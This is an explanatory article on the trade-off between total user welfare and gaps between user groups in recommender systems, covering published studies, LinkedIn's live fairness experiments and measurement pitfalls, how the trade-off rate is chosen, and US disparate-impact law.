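Closing the first seven-eighths of the gap costs 19% of total welfare. Closing the last eighth costs another 45 percentage points.

The loss in total benefit also depends on how many people the change helps. If group B made up 40% of users, always showing y would reduce total benefit by only 3%. If B made up 1%, the reduction would be 30%, because the platform would be giving 99 people a worse item to help one. The average change also doesn't show how each group is affected. With B at 20%, showing y reduces total benefit by 19%, but each member of A loses 30% while the benefit to each member of B triples.

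For this reason, some researchers look at the person who loses most. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) credit the term "price of fairness" to a 2011 article by Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, but apply it to the worst-off user. They express each user's utility as a share of what the user's favourite item would give, then calculate how far the lowest share falls when the platform also guarantees something to producers. Others count lost revenue, so a 20% price of fairness can mean quite different things in different studies.

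### Diverse tastes

Suppose a service shows each user one of two items, each from a different producer. Every user values their favourite at 0.9 and the other item at 0.1. The service must give both producers equal benefit, measured as a share of what each would get if everyone saw its item. If half the users prefer each item, the service can do this by showing everyone their favourite, and every user gets 0.9. If all users prefer the same item, it has to show each item half the time, and every user gets 0.5 on average.

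| Users who prefer the first item | Price for the worst-off user |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 19% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 100% | 44% |

With an 80–20 split, the service always shows the second item to the people who prefer it and shows it to the majority 22% of the time, so the majority bears the whole loss.

Greenwood and colleagues prove this pattern for any number of items when two types of user rank them in exactly opposite orders. The loss of total benefit is smallest when the two types are equally common and grows as either becomes more common than the other.

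Greenwood and colleagues also built a recommender for computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. In each run, they recommended one of 200 papers from 2020 to each of about 500 authors, who stood in for readers. Utility was the textual similarity between a paper and the closest of the reader's own earlier papers. Guaranteeing the worst-off paper up to about 90% of the most utility it could get had little effect on the worst-off reader, but higher guarantees quickly reduced that reader's utility. The loss was larger when all the readers came from one cluster of similar authors. Greenwood and colleagues therefore advise platforms to apply such guarantees across all their users rather than separately within each sub-market.

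The pattern held in smaller tests with other definitions of fairness, including Nash welfare. The main doubt is whether similarity is a good measure of utility. It predicted which papers the authors later cited, but with an adjusted R² of only 0.09, so it may be a poor guide to how much a reader would lose by not seeing a particular paper.

Diverse tastes let a personalised service be fair to producers with little loss of total benefit, because it can send each item to the people who want it. But when everyone gets the same ranking, diverse tastes make it harder to be fair to different user groups without losing total benefit. The gap between A and B exists only because they disagree about x.

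The film experiment by Wang and Joachims shows that narrowing the utility gap can reduce total benefit only slightly when tastes overlap. They assigned genre preferences to men and women so that each group gave a quarter of its interest to the genres the other group mainly liked. Every user saw rankings from the same policy.

| Policy | Average utility | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 1.518 | 0 |
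| Fair exposure for film groups | 1.509 | 0.6% |
| Concave welfare for user groups | 1.498 | 1.3% |
| Both | 1.489 | 1.9% |

The two losses added up. With the 1.3% loss, the user-fairness score, converted to the same scale as utility, rose by 2%. As the researchers made the groups' tastes less similar, the utility of the women, who were the minority, fell further behind that of the men, even under the policy designed to be fair to users. The small losses therefore reflect the invented tastes as much as the method.

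### Longer lists

Most services show more than one item at a time. *Equity by Design?* tests lists of one, five and ten items on film ratings from MovieLens, product reviews from Amazon and a simulated market. Each test guarantees every producer a minimum number of appearances, set as a fraction of the largest number that all producers could be guaranteed at once. With one item per list, mean user utility hardly changed as this fraction rose. With ten items, guaranteeing the largest possible number reduced mean user utility by 15–25%.

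For example, suppose ten users each have a different favourite among ten films, worth 1 to them. One of the films is a blockbuster that is also worth 0.8 to the other nine users. All other values are 0.2. With one film per list, everyone sees their favourite and each film appears once, so equal exposure doesn't reduce total utility. With two films per list, the nine users all have the blockbuster as their second choice, and showing it to all of them brings total utility to 17.4. But if every film has to appear exactly twice, only one of the nine can see it, and the total falls by 28% to 12.6.

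Longer lists don't by themselves increase the loss of total benefit. If the second choices were as varied as the first, there would be no loss with two-film lists either. If each list had room for all ten films, every film would appear in every list and the guarantee would have no effect. A list of ten from a catalogue of 1,680 films is far too short for that.

*Equity by Design?* says that Greenwood and colleagues' earlier finding of fairness without a tradeoff depends on one-item lists and on having far more users than producers. But their theorem doesn't require that imbalance, and their main test had only 2.5 readers per paper. Diversity is the better explanation, and *Equity by Design?* also gives it when discussing why a tradeoff appears.

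Its one-item result on MovieLens is weak evidence either way. The dataset has 943 users and 1,680 films, so at least 737 films cannot appear when each user sees one item. The highest possible minimum is therefore zero, and the "full" guarantee requires nothing. The flat results on the Amazon data and the simulated market are more informative, because both have as many users as items and the guarantee requires the platform to show every item once.

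### Spare attention

Users lose little from a guarantee when the platform can meet it by replacing items that are only slightly more relevant. When one item replaces another, the user loses the difference in relevance multiplied by the attention that the position receives, and the new item's producer gains that attention. The user's loss per unit of exposure is therefore the difference in relevance. For an item with relevance 0.5, this loss is 0.4 if it replaces an item with relevance 0.9 in first place, but only 0.1 if it replaces one with relevance 0.6 in tenth place.

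Giving a place in a list to a rarely shown item sometimes doesn't reduce the list's relevance. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* uses lists of ten on six datasets. On two of them, one of short videos and one of jokes, half of the users had six or fewer relevant items in the test data. A system that knew those items in advance could put them at the top and fill the remaining places with the items shown least. On most measures, such lists came close to both the highest possible relevance and equal exposure. Some of those remaining places aren't really free, though, because the data don't record everything that a user would have liked.

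*Equity by Design?* treats all ten places as getting equal attention. With logarithmic weights, tenth place gets 29% of the attention first place gets, so an appearance there is worth much less to a producer than the paper assumes. But if most attention goes to the top, a list of ten also behaves more like a list of one, where fairness barely reduced total benefit. The 15–25% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real ranked list.

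### Tastes the platform gets wrong

Both studies use estimated preferences to calculate how much total benefit is lost to fairness, and random errors in the estimates can exaggerate that loss. A platform shows the items with the highest predicted relevance, and some of them are at the top because the prediction was too high. Suppose two items are equally good for someone, but the system rates them at 0.8 and 0.7. Showing the second instead of the first appears to reduce the benefit by 12.5%, when the person loses nothing.

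When the platform knows little about some users, errors in its estimates can instead hide the total benefit lost by narrowing the gap. Suppose a service has three films and shows each user one. Half the users value films a, b and c at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.1 and 1. A third of all users are new. The service assumes they have average tastes, so it estimates their values as 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5.

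To treat the producers as equally as possible, the service has to show film b to someone. It estimates that a new user gets 0.5 from a or c, a known user gets 1 from their favourite, and either gets 0.1 from b. The best solution by these estimates therefore shows b to new users every time and to known users only a quarter of the time. The new users get 0.1. They would have got 0.5 on average without the guarantee, and 0.55 with it if the service had known their tastes.

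Greenwood and colleagues prove that, in their model, misjudging new users lowers the worst-off user's utility by at most half of what is achievable when producers have no guarantee, but the loss can approach 100% with the full guarantee. This happens even though the objective is to maximise the worst-off user's utility, because the system identifies that user from its own estimates.

The test on preprints did not confirm the worst case. It treated 10% of the readers as new and gave them the average preferences of the rest. The worst-off readers did so badly without a guarantee for producers that adding one made little difference. In the smaller tests with two other definitions of fairness, misjudged preferences did more harm as the guarantee approached its maximum. Neither result is very reassuring for minorities. If a platform has little data on a group and assumes its members have average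 tastes, a strict guarantee for producers is likely to send them the items that nobody else wants.

### The cost of helping the worst-served groups

*Equity by Design?* also compares ways of protecting groups of users, using nine groups of MovieLens users sorted by genre, 18 groups of Amazon users sorted by product category, and ten groups in a simulated market. When the objective was mean utility or the utility of the worst-off individual, some groups received recommendations that were 20–40% less relevant than those of the best-served groups. Minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss of the worst-off groups, narrowed these differences. The paper reports no meaningful loss for the other groups, but it doesn't quantify the change in total benefit or break down the 20–40% range by dataset.

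Maximising the lowest individual utility fails to protect groups because one person can determine the result. If a user with unusual tastes can never get a utility above 0.3, every policy that gives this user 0.3 ties for the best score, whether the rest of the group gets 0.4 or 0.8. Group averages are less sensitive to a single user.

CVaR may contribute little to the improvement. The paper's tests of different solvers on the Amazon data use α = 0.95, which means CVaR averages the loss over the worst-off 5% of groups. With 18 groups, 5% is less than one group, so CVaR equals the loss of the worst-off group. If the comparison of objectives used the same setting, applying the max-min rule to groups would have done equally well.

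The total utility lost by helping the worst-off also depends on the objective. In tests on music and friend recommendation, Do and colleagues found that their welfare functions helped worse-off users with a smaller loss of total utility than the comparison methods. The loss still grows as α falls, and in their framework the platform chooses α.

*Equity by Design?* suggests that fairness to producers can also increase total benefit. In its simulations, guarantees of about 30–60% of the maximum often increased the share of items sold. But each item could sell only once, so spreading attention stopped many buyers from being sent to the same item. This limit is realistic for second-hand clothes but not for films or songs, which never sell out. The simulated gains in sales value are even weaker evidence, because the researchers had no real revenue data and assumed that less popular items were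 worth more. Showing those items therefore raised the total almost by construction, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Why one setting is not enough

Researchers sometimes compare two methods at the same λ, which can mislead because the effect of λ depends on how each method measures the gap. Suppose both methods maximise W − λD with λ = 0.3, but the first defines D as the absolute difference between the groups' utilities and the second defines it as their standard deviation. With two groups counted once each, the standard deviation is half the difference, so the second method's penalty is half as strong. The first method chooses y and loses 19% of the total benefit, while the second chooses x and loses none. The second method loses less only because it does not reduce the gap. Doubling its λ would make the two methods identical.

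Comparing methods at the same level of welfare, or at the same gap, avoids this problem. In *Understanding Accuracy-Fairness Trade-offs in Re-ranking through Elasticity in Economics*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tuned most of their methods to keep about 99% of the original ranking accuracy, then compared how equally the methods treated groups of items. They could not do this for every method. Tax-rank, for example, kept only 71% on Amazon music data with lists of five. Its fairness score was much better than the others', but the comparison means little because Tax-rank gave up so much more accuracy. Even a matched comparison covers only one point on the trade-off curve, so the best method at 99% of the original accuracy may not be the best at 90%.

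The fairness score in that study averages over a whole family of measures, where each group's share is its part of the total utility:

f(t) = sign(1 − t) × (Σ share^(1−t))^(1/t)

Higher values of f indicate a fairer split. If two groups have shares of 75% and 25%, f is 1.6 at t = −1, compared with 2 at equality. At t = 2 it is −2.31, compared with −2. Negative values of t emphasise the groups with the most and large positive values emphasise those with the least, so plotting f against t shows what kind of fairness a method provides. The single score averages over t from −49 to 51. Over most of that range f depends almost entirely on the largest or smallest share, so the groups in between have little effect on the score.

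### Elasticity

Economists measure responses with elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1%. Here, it is the percentage of total welfare, W, lost when the gap shrinks by 1%. Starting from x, closing 1% of the gap lowers W by 0.22%. As the policy approaches y, the loss falls to 0.03%, mainly because 1% of a small gap is very little. Beyond y, where the platform has to bring in z, the loss jumps to 0.56%.

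Xu and colleagues use the word for something else. They compare a fairness rule with a sales tax, part of which sellers pass on to buyers. In their analogy, the rule taxes well-off groups of items, and users bear part of the tax as less accurate lists. Their elasticity is the rate at which the fairness measure trades the utility of one item group against that of another. If the groups have utilities of 3 and 1 and t is 1 or −1, an extra unit counts three times as much for the poorer group. (The paper defines the rate in opposite directions in two places, so its formulas need care.)

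The designer's choice of measure sets this rate, which is how much total benefit the designer is willing to give up for a smaller gap. The price of fairness depends instead on the catalogue and the users' tastes, so a platform still has to measure how its own W changes.

### Distance from the trade-off curve

Another approach is to score a system by how far it is from the best available compromise. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* calls its version DPFR, for distance to the Pareto frontier of fairness and relevance. It works in four steps:

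1. Use the test data to build the most relevant lists possible for all users.
2. Replace the items shown most often with those shown least, one at a time, and record relevance and equality of exposure after each change.
3. Choose a point on the resulting curve, such as the midpoint.
4. Measure each system's distance from that point.

Suppose the chosen point has 0.8 for both relevance and fairness. A system with 0.3 for relevance and 0.8 for fairness has an average of 0.55 and is 0.50 away from that point. A system with 0.5 for both has a lower average, 0.50, but is closer to the point, at 0.42. The average therefore favours the first system, while DPFR, which uses distance, favours the second. In tests with real recommenders, the two methods disagreed about the best system in 29% of cases. With artificial recommendations of widely varying relevance, they disagreed in 74%.

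The curve seems accurate, at least on a small scale. In samples of at most five users, where the researchers could check every possible set of recommendations, it matched the true curve exactly at least 93% of the time on every dataset. But it relies on knowing which items users would choose, which no working system can know. On data from Last.fm, the recommender with the most relevant results had an NDCG of 0.26, while the curve reaches 1. Most of that difference comes from the difficulty of predicting tastes, so a better balance between relevance and fairness would not remove it. DPFR also covers only the exposure of individual items, although the same idea would work for gaps between user groups.

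### Gains that only look free

A platform can reduce a gap and raise total welfare at the same time if it starts below the trade-off curve. Suppose it shows everyone item v from the earlier example, with a W of 0.712 and a gap of 0.44. If it switches to a mixture of 40% x and 60% y, W rises by 4.5% to 0.744, the gap falls to 0.38, and both groups are better off. The welfare gain comes from dropping v. Compared with the W of 0.84 that the platform could get by showing everyone x, the new policy loses 11% of welfare.

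The same thing happens with real recommenders. On the short-video data in the DPFR study, re-ranking a simple nearest-neighbour method's results to spread exposure raised NDCG from 0.009 to 0.011 and lowered the Gini index of exposure from 0.47 to 0.24. But the best model on the same data had an NDCG of 0.038, so the starting point was poor, as it was for Microsoft's search data in the Amazon study.

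Platforms often change their model and their fairness rule together, which makes the loss from the fairness rule even harder to see. On the Last.fm data, replacing the nearest-neighbour method with a newer model called NCL would raise NDCG from 0.245 to 0.261. Swapping some popular items for less popular ones would then lower it to 0.252, reducing NDCG by 3%. A before-and-after comparison of the two changes together would miss this loss, because it would show NDCG rising from 0.245 to 0.252 and the Gini index falling from 0.90 to 0.84, an improvement on both objectives.

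## What have experiments on live services found?

Most estimates of how much social welfare is lost by narrowing a utility gap come from simulations or stored data. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of one branch of recommender research, notes that such offline evaluation is still the most common kind. An A/B test on a live service also captures how people react to a change. LinkedIn has published detailed accounts of two programmes that used A/B tests to look for unequal effects.

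### Inequality in thousands of tests

The first programme, which Saint-Jacques and colleagues described in 2020, covered every experiment LinkedIn had run over the previous year. For each one, they calculated the Atkinson index of a metric such as visits or job applications in the treatment group, then subtracted the index in the control group. A result of +0.01 means that someone with the chosen aversion to inequality would give up about 1% of visits to avoid the change. The index compares individuals, so the method doesn't need anyone's gender or ethnicity. Every month, a team picked the experiments with the largest effects in either direction and asked the people running them about the effects, which were often unintended.

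Changes that left the average the same often still affected some users. When LinkedIn promoted one feature, it found no average harm to the rest of the site, but engagement became more unequal, and the company eventually cancelled the change.

Several other changes reduced inequality:

- Instant notifications told active job seekers about suitable vacancies within minutes. Applications rose, and the gap between well-connected and poorly connected members narrowed.
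- One or two notifications in a new member's first week raised average engagement and mainly helped people at risk of leaving.
- Faster and more reliable pages helped the least active members most.
- An app for slow connections and devices improved both average engagement and equality.

These cases suggest that a platform can sometimes narrow a gap while raising the average. But it's hard to say how often this happens, because Saint-Jacques and colleagues don't report how many experiments improved both and how many improved one at the expense of the other. For confidentiality, they also multiplied the effects of the job notifications by a random number before publishing them, so the true sizes are unknown. And when a team picks the most extreme results from thousands of experiments, some will be extreme partly by luck.

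LinkedIn also tried combining several notifications into one, which reduced inequality because it mostly affected the most active members. These members may have welcomed fewer interruptions, but the inequality index would also fall if a change made them worse off without helping anyone else, so a platform has to check whose metrics changed.

Kahn (2020) reported in *LinkedIn tries to improve equality across its site* that product managers had to consider a change's effect on inequality but could launch it even if it increased inequality.

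### Less inequality in the test, more on the site

An experiment can reduce inequality among its participants while increasing it across the whole site. Suppose 60% of members visit once a week, 20% visit five times and 20% visit ten times. An experiment includes only the two more active groups and raises the middle group from five visits to eight. With ε = 0.5, the Atkinson index among participants falls from 0.029 to 0.003. Across the whole site it rises from 0.216 to 0.230, because the gap between the middle group and the 60% who visit once has widened. Nobody is worse off, but a company that keeps running such experiments will keep improving the site for people who already use it a lot.

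Saint-Jacques and colleagues estimate the site-wide effect by comparing two hypothetical versions of the site, one where everyone in the targeted groups behaves like the treatment group and one where they all behave like the control group. Members outside the experiment keep their current numbers in both. This assumes the change doesn't affect those members, which may be wrong on a job site. If notifications bring in more applicants for the same vacancies, people who didn't get the notifications may find it harder to get hired.

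### A gender gap that opened and faded

In the second programme, Friedberg and colleagues used DER, the disparity measure based on group shares. An automatic system calculated DER for both arms of many experiments and sent an alert when the difference between the arms was extreme. Unlike the Atkinson index, DER requires group labels, and the system's only gender labels were men and women.

One alert concerned a 2021 initiative to get members to visit more often, which included over 100 experiments on features such as posting and building a network. LinkedIn excluded 2% of members from all of these experiments. Comparing a holdout group like this with other members can reveal a combined effect even when the effect of each change is too small to notice.

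Between 22 October and 7 November 2021, members who got the changes viewed significantly more jobs and pages than the holdout, but the site moved further from gender parity. To find out why, Friedberg and colleagues used a causal tree, which repeatedly splits members into two groups where the evidence for different treatment effects is strongest, then estimates the effects again on separate data. The tree used 15 features, including gender, country, number of connections and recent activity. Among active members, men and women responded similarly. Among dormant members, the changes led men to visit more often and women to visit less often.

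By January 2022, when all the changes were in place, the average gains had grown and the effect on gender parity had faded, although the estimates were still slightly negative. Dormant men and women still differed, but their confidence intervals now overlapped. Friedberg and colleagues think that later changes probably reduced the gap. Chance may also explain some of the fading, since an alert is most likely when random variation has made a gap look larger than it is. They also warn that the pattern doesn't prove the product was unfair, because differences in behaviour outside LinkedIn could explain it.

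### Why DER is hard to test near parity

Both programmes calculate their margins of error with the delta method, which treats a formula as a straight line near the measured value. The error in the result is then the error in the input multiplied by the line's slope. This works well for the Atkinson index. On real LinkedIn metrics, the delta method's variance estimate was typically within 4% of the estimate from resampling the data.

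DER has a problem near parity. With two groups, DER = r², where r is the difference between the group averages divided by their sum. The slope of r² is 2r, so:

standard error of DER ≈ 2 × |r| × standard error of r

If r is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.01, DER is 0.010 with a standard error of 0.002. At exact parity (r = 0), the slope of DER with respect to r is zero, so the estimated standard error of DER is also zero. Confidence intervals near parity can therefore be much too narrow. For example, if the true r is 0.01 but the sample estimate is 0.001, the 95% interval for DER ends at about 0.00004, below the true value of 0.0001.

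When an experiment compares two equally large arms, the test is too conservative. If both arms are exactly at parity, the test statistic varies only half as much as the test assumes, so a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about once in 11,000 times. Real changes are also harder to detect. If the control arm is at parity, r in the treatment arm has to move by about 3.9 standard errors to count as significant, compared with 2.8 if the platform tests r directly.

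A small holdout can have the opposite problem. Suppose the platform holds out 2% of members, and the true r is the same in both arms and as large as the standard error of r in the holdout. Sometimes the holdout will look almost perfectly equal by chance, so its estimated error almost disappears and the difference between the arms looks significant. In this setup, a 5% test gives a false alarm about 10% of the time. Friedberg and colleagues note that exact equality is unusual in practice, but being close to equality is enough to cause these errors. Testing r instead of DER avoids them and shows which group is ahead.

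### False alarms across many tests

LinkedIn ran hundreds of A/B tests a day and tracked many metrics in each. With 1,000 comparisons and a 5% threshold, about 50 results would look significant even if no change had any effect. Friedberg and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so in this example a result needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, provided the individual p-values are accurate.

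They checked the system on simulated data made to resemble LinkedIn's, with 1,000 experiments in each of 100 runs. About 5% of the experiments affected the two groups differently. They compared DER alerts with a simpler method that tests whether the treatment effect is the same in both groups:

| | DER alerts | Comparing group lifts |
|---|---|---|
| False discoveries | 0% | 80.9% |
| Real differences detected | 73.9% | 78.3% |
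| Real differences of at least 1% detected | 85% | 82.5% |
| Largest 2.5% of DER values detected | 96% | 100% |

DER alerts missed about a quarter of the real differences but raised no false alarms, which matters if engineers are to take them seriously.

The result for group lifts is suspiciously bad, because a sound test with the same correction should almost never give a false positive. Friedberg and colleagues point to known problems with this kind of comparison, often in data that vary over time. The simulation's proportional treatment effects may be a better explanation. Suppose one group makes ten visits and the other six, and a change raises both by 5%. The first group gains 0.5 visits and the second 0.3. A test of absolute gains would correctly find a difference, but the simulation would count it as a false discovery. DER would not change, because it is scale-invariant. If this is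 the cause, a test of percentage gains might have done much better.

### Missing and private group labels

These group comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. Kahn reported that in 2020 LinkedIn had no data on ethnicity or religion for most members and looked instead at people with few connections or little activity. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) analyses a test of a free benefit for people booking hotels, with 18.5 million observations in each arm. It points out that even a large platform may not be able to collect or infer every user's country of origin and store it securely. A model that predicts who will benefit from a change can still be biased for some groups when the labels are available.

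Storing this information with deliberate errors can protect people who do share it. *Privacy Aware Experimentation over Sensitive Groups* (Friedberg and Rogers, 2022) describes a scheme that randomly switches some people's group labels, so nobody can be sure of a person's group from the stored label. At one privacy setting with two groups, each label has a 27% chance of being switched. The company can use the same stored labels for any number of experiments without weakening this protection, whereas adding fresh noise to each experiment's results would weaken it as experiments accumulated.

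The errors make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size click 10% and 8% of the time. After the switching, people recorded in the first group click 9.46% of the time and people recorded in the second click 8.54%, so the gap appears to be 0.92 percentage points instead of 2. Dividing by 0.46, the difference between 73% and 27%, recovers the true gap. But this multiplies the margin of error by about 2.2, so the platform needs nearly five times as many users for the same precision.

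With two groups, random switching can't create a gap where none exists, so an ordinary test for any gap remains valid, but an ordinary confidence interval is invalid because its centre is 0.92. With more groups, even a test for a gap between two of them can fail, because the errors bring people from all the other groups into both, and these people make up a larger share of a small group's records than of a large group's.

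Friedberg and Rogers therefore account for the switching in their test. They calculate what the recorded totals would look like for any set of true group averages, then find the averages that best fit the data under a hypothesis, such as "the gap is the same in both arms of the A/B test". If even the best fit is poor, they reject the hypothesis. In simulations, their confidence intervals contained the true change in the gap, while ordinary intervals missed it.

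### An audit without stored labels

LinkedIn later decided not to store noisy labels for race and ethnicity. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, explain that the company didn't want any lasting link between members and labels, especially labels that might be wrong. Only about 6% of its US members had reported their race or ethnicity, and they were not a representative sample.

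The system that LinkedIn uses instead estimates each member's probability of belonging to six racial and ethnic categories, mainly from surname and location. One team holds these probabilities and another holds the ranking results. Encryption lets them calculate group averages together without seeing each other's data, and they delete the individual records afterwards. Each member counts towards every group in proportion to the probabilities:

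group average = Σ (probability of belonging to the group × quality of the member's ranking) / Σ (probability of belonging to the group)

The audit used NDCG to measure the quality of a live job recommender's rankings. The confidence intervals of all six groups overlapped, so LinkedIn classified the system as having low bias. A second audit, of a system that ranks members, found no sign that it placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members too low in the top six positions.

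This is weaker evidence of equality than it sounds. Uncertain probabilities shrink the measured gap, just as noisy labels do. If two groups of equal size have average NDCGs of 0.50 and 0.40, and everyone is assigned a 70% probability of belonging to their true group, the audit would measure 0.47 and 0.43. The confidence intervals don't account for errors in the probabilities. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is also stricter than testing the difference directly, since for two equally precise averages the gap must be about 40% larger.

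Oddly, every group's average in the audit was below 80% of the figure for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is because the audit had to leave out people outside the US and residents of some states. If so, the recommender may work better for the people left out, by a margin that could be larger than any gap between the audited groups.

### Live tests at other companies

Osoba and colleagues also describe audits at two other companies. Airbnb measures racial gaps in how often hosts accept bookings. An outside partner assigns perceived race from names and profile photos, according to Friedberg and Rogers, and Airbnb groups users with similar records to hide their identities. Meta estimates race from surname and location to check who sees its adverts. Both systems can reveal a gap, but not how much total benefit would change if the company closed it.

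Recent live tests of recommenders tend to report averages. *ConAlign* (2026) used 10% of traffic on the Chinese video service Kuaishou to test a method for recovering interests that biased training had suppressed. The number of videos people watched to the end rose by 0.28%, and retention improved. These averages don't show whether the method helped people with unusual tastes the most, as might be expected.

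Results can also depend on when they are measured. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo and Yao (2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign meant to weaken habits of heavy use. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, and overall use rose by 2.18%. The promoted videos revealed demand that the recommender had not detected. It learned from the new data and kept showing similar content, so the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. A change that narrows a gap between groups during a two-week test could also have a different effect after the system retrains on the resulting data.

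*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviews research on systems that learn from the behaviour they influence. Of the studies it covers, 54% measured only performance, 17% measured only fairness and 29% measured both. A/B tests and industry studies mostly used performance metrics.

Very few published live results connect total welfare with the gap between user groups. None of these companies reports both figures for several settings of the same system, which is the minimum for drawing a trade-off curve. LinkedIn's holdout comes closest, because the same changes raised average activity and widened the gender gap, but it compares only two versions of the site. Hsu and colleagues' method could trace the curve, but they tested it on simulated group preferences. A platform that already tests different serving weights could supply much of the missing evidence by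 publishing each group's average and margin of error alongside the overall result.

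## Who sets the exchange rate, and what does the law allow?

An optimisation program can find the best policy for any given λ, cap or ε, but someone has to choose that number, whether an engineer, a manager, the users or a court. In the example with items x, y and z, when λ = 0.20 the best policy is to always show x, and when λ = 0.25 it is to always show y. Both solutions are correct. They differ because λ is the amount of average benefit the designer would give up to remove one unit of gap.

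### Asking people what they would give up

Saint-Jacques and colleagues propose choice experiments to find a decision-maker's ε, the aversion to inequality in the Atkinson index. The decision-maker compares two ways of dividing a metric, such as visits, between two people. One division is more equal but has a lower total. The experimenter asks what total would make the two equally good, then solves this equation for ε:

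T₁ × (1 − A(s₁, ε)) = T₂ × (1 − A(s₂, ε))

Here T is the total, s is the share of the person with more, and A is the Atkinson index.

Suppose the first option is 100 visits split 80 to 20, and the second is an even split of a smaller total. A manager says that 90 visits split evenly would be just as good. The index is zero for an even split, so the right-hand side is 90. With ε = 0.5, the left-hand side is twice the square of the average of √80 and √20, which is 2 × 6.708², or 90. The manager's ε is therefore 0.5. Other answers lead to other values of ε. The table shows the best policy for each value in the example with x and y:

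| Evenly split total judged as good as 80 and 20 | ε | Best policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Always x | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0.5 | Always x | 0.80 |
| 80 | 1 | 73% x, 27% y | 0.61 |
| 64 | 2 | 34% x, 66% y | 0.34 |

A manager who would sacrifice a tenth of all visits for an even split probably feels strongly about equality, but the resulting ε leaves the gap between A and B unchanged. In this example, any answer above about 86 also leaves the gap unchanged. It is therefore worth showing people the policy their answer produces before using that answer.

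A second question can test whether a single ε fits the manager's preferences. If the first answer implied ε = 0.5, the manager should find an even split of 99 visits as good as 100 visits split 60 to 40. If the manager would accept an even split of only 95, that implies an ε of about 2.5, and no single ε can represent both answers. The manager may care about any departure from equality, rather than mainly about large ones.

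A 0.01 rise in the index is equivalent to losing exactly 1% of visits only when the index starts at zero. If it rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the equivalent loss is 0.01/0.80, or 1.25%.

### Choosing from a list, and who gets to choose

Decision-makers can instead choose a policy from the trade-off curve, without answering abstract questions about ε. If they see only total welfare and the gap, z looks like the option for people who care most about equality, even though it is worse than y for both groups. They can see this if they are also shown each group's utility.

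A platform could also consult its users, but choosing how to count their views also means choosing a weight. In a simple vote between x and y, the 80% of users in group A would choose x, so the vote would favor the majority, just as maximizing total welfare does. Asking people to choose without knowing their group doesn't necessarily help, because someone with an 80% chance of being in A expects 0.84 from x and 0.68 from y, and would choose y only if they strongly wanted to avoid the worst outcome.

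Representatives of the two groups could negotiate as equals. If they settle on the policy with the highest product of the two group utilities, they choose y. If the product weights each group by its size, as in the earlier calculation of Nash welfare, the best policy shows x 73% of the time. So the number of representatives each group has can matter as much as what they say. Including producers would complicate the negotiation further because they want exposure, which is a different kind of benefit.

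### When "welfare" means engagement

All these methods assume that the metric measures something good for users. Hsu and colleagues describe a product manager who picks outcomes, like clicks, as stand-ins for the metric they have to improve, such as engagement or network growth. They assume that these choices reflect what users want, which they say gives the designer the benefit of the doubt. The choice experiments at LinkedIn likewise measure how many sessions, a business metric, someone would give up.

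If the assumption fails, the exchange rate trades off quantities that don't measure welfare. Suppose members of group A visit a job site ten times before finding work and members of group B visit six times. A disparity measure based on visits puts B behind, although B may be better served. In Luo and Yao's study, a campaign against heavy use increased late-night viewing, which an objective based on viewing would have counted as a gain in welfare. A designer can reduce the problem by using outcomes such as hires, or by asking users later whether the recommendations helped. These measures are slower and noisier, and the gap between groups is already harder to measure than the average.

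### Different treatment and different effects

US law distinguishes between two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended it. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* explains that the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in 1971, in Griggs v. Duke Power. Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main law on employment discrimination, in 1991. An employer can defend a rule that has a disparate impact by showing that it is a business necessity, according to Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire*. In 2015 the Supreme Court also accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

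These laws chiefly cover jobs, housing and credit. A gap in film recommendations between people with different tastes would rarely raise either issue.

Hsu and colleagues use one set of serving weights for everyone to avoid disparate treatment. In the earlier job-site example, separate weights for A and B raised welfare and narrowed the gap without making anyone worse off. But if A and B are men and women, the site would be ranking vacancies by a formula that depends on the user's sex. Good results for both groups would not by themselves make that lawful.

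Their alternative uses group labels to measure results during tuning and then applies the same weights to everyone. It is unsettled whether this counts as disparate treatment. Changing one person's label would not change that person's ranking, which suggests that it doesn't, but the platform chose the weights partly because of their effect on a particular group.

Ricci v. DeStefano, a 2009 Supreme Court case, offers some guidance. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But it also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Tuning weights before launch resembles designing the test, while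 changing the weights of a live service because one group is doing too well is closer to throwing out the results. Bayesian optimisation on live users involves some of both. The comparison is loose, because the firefighters had already taken the exam and expected promotion, while users have no similar claim to next week's ranking.

### What changed in federal enforcement after 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. Under the order, all federal agencies were to give such cases low priority, and the administration was to review existing investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on the theory (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). The order also asked the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws on disparate impact (National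 Association of Realtors, *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*).

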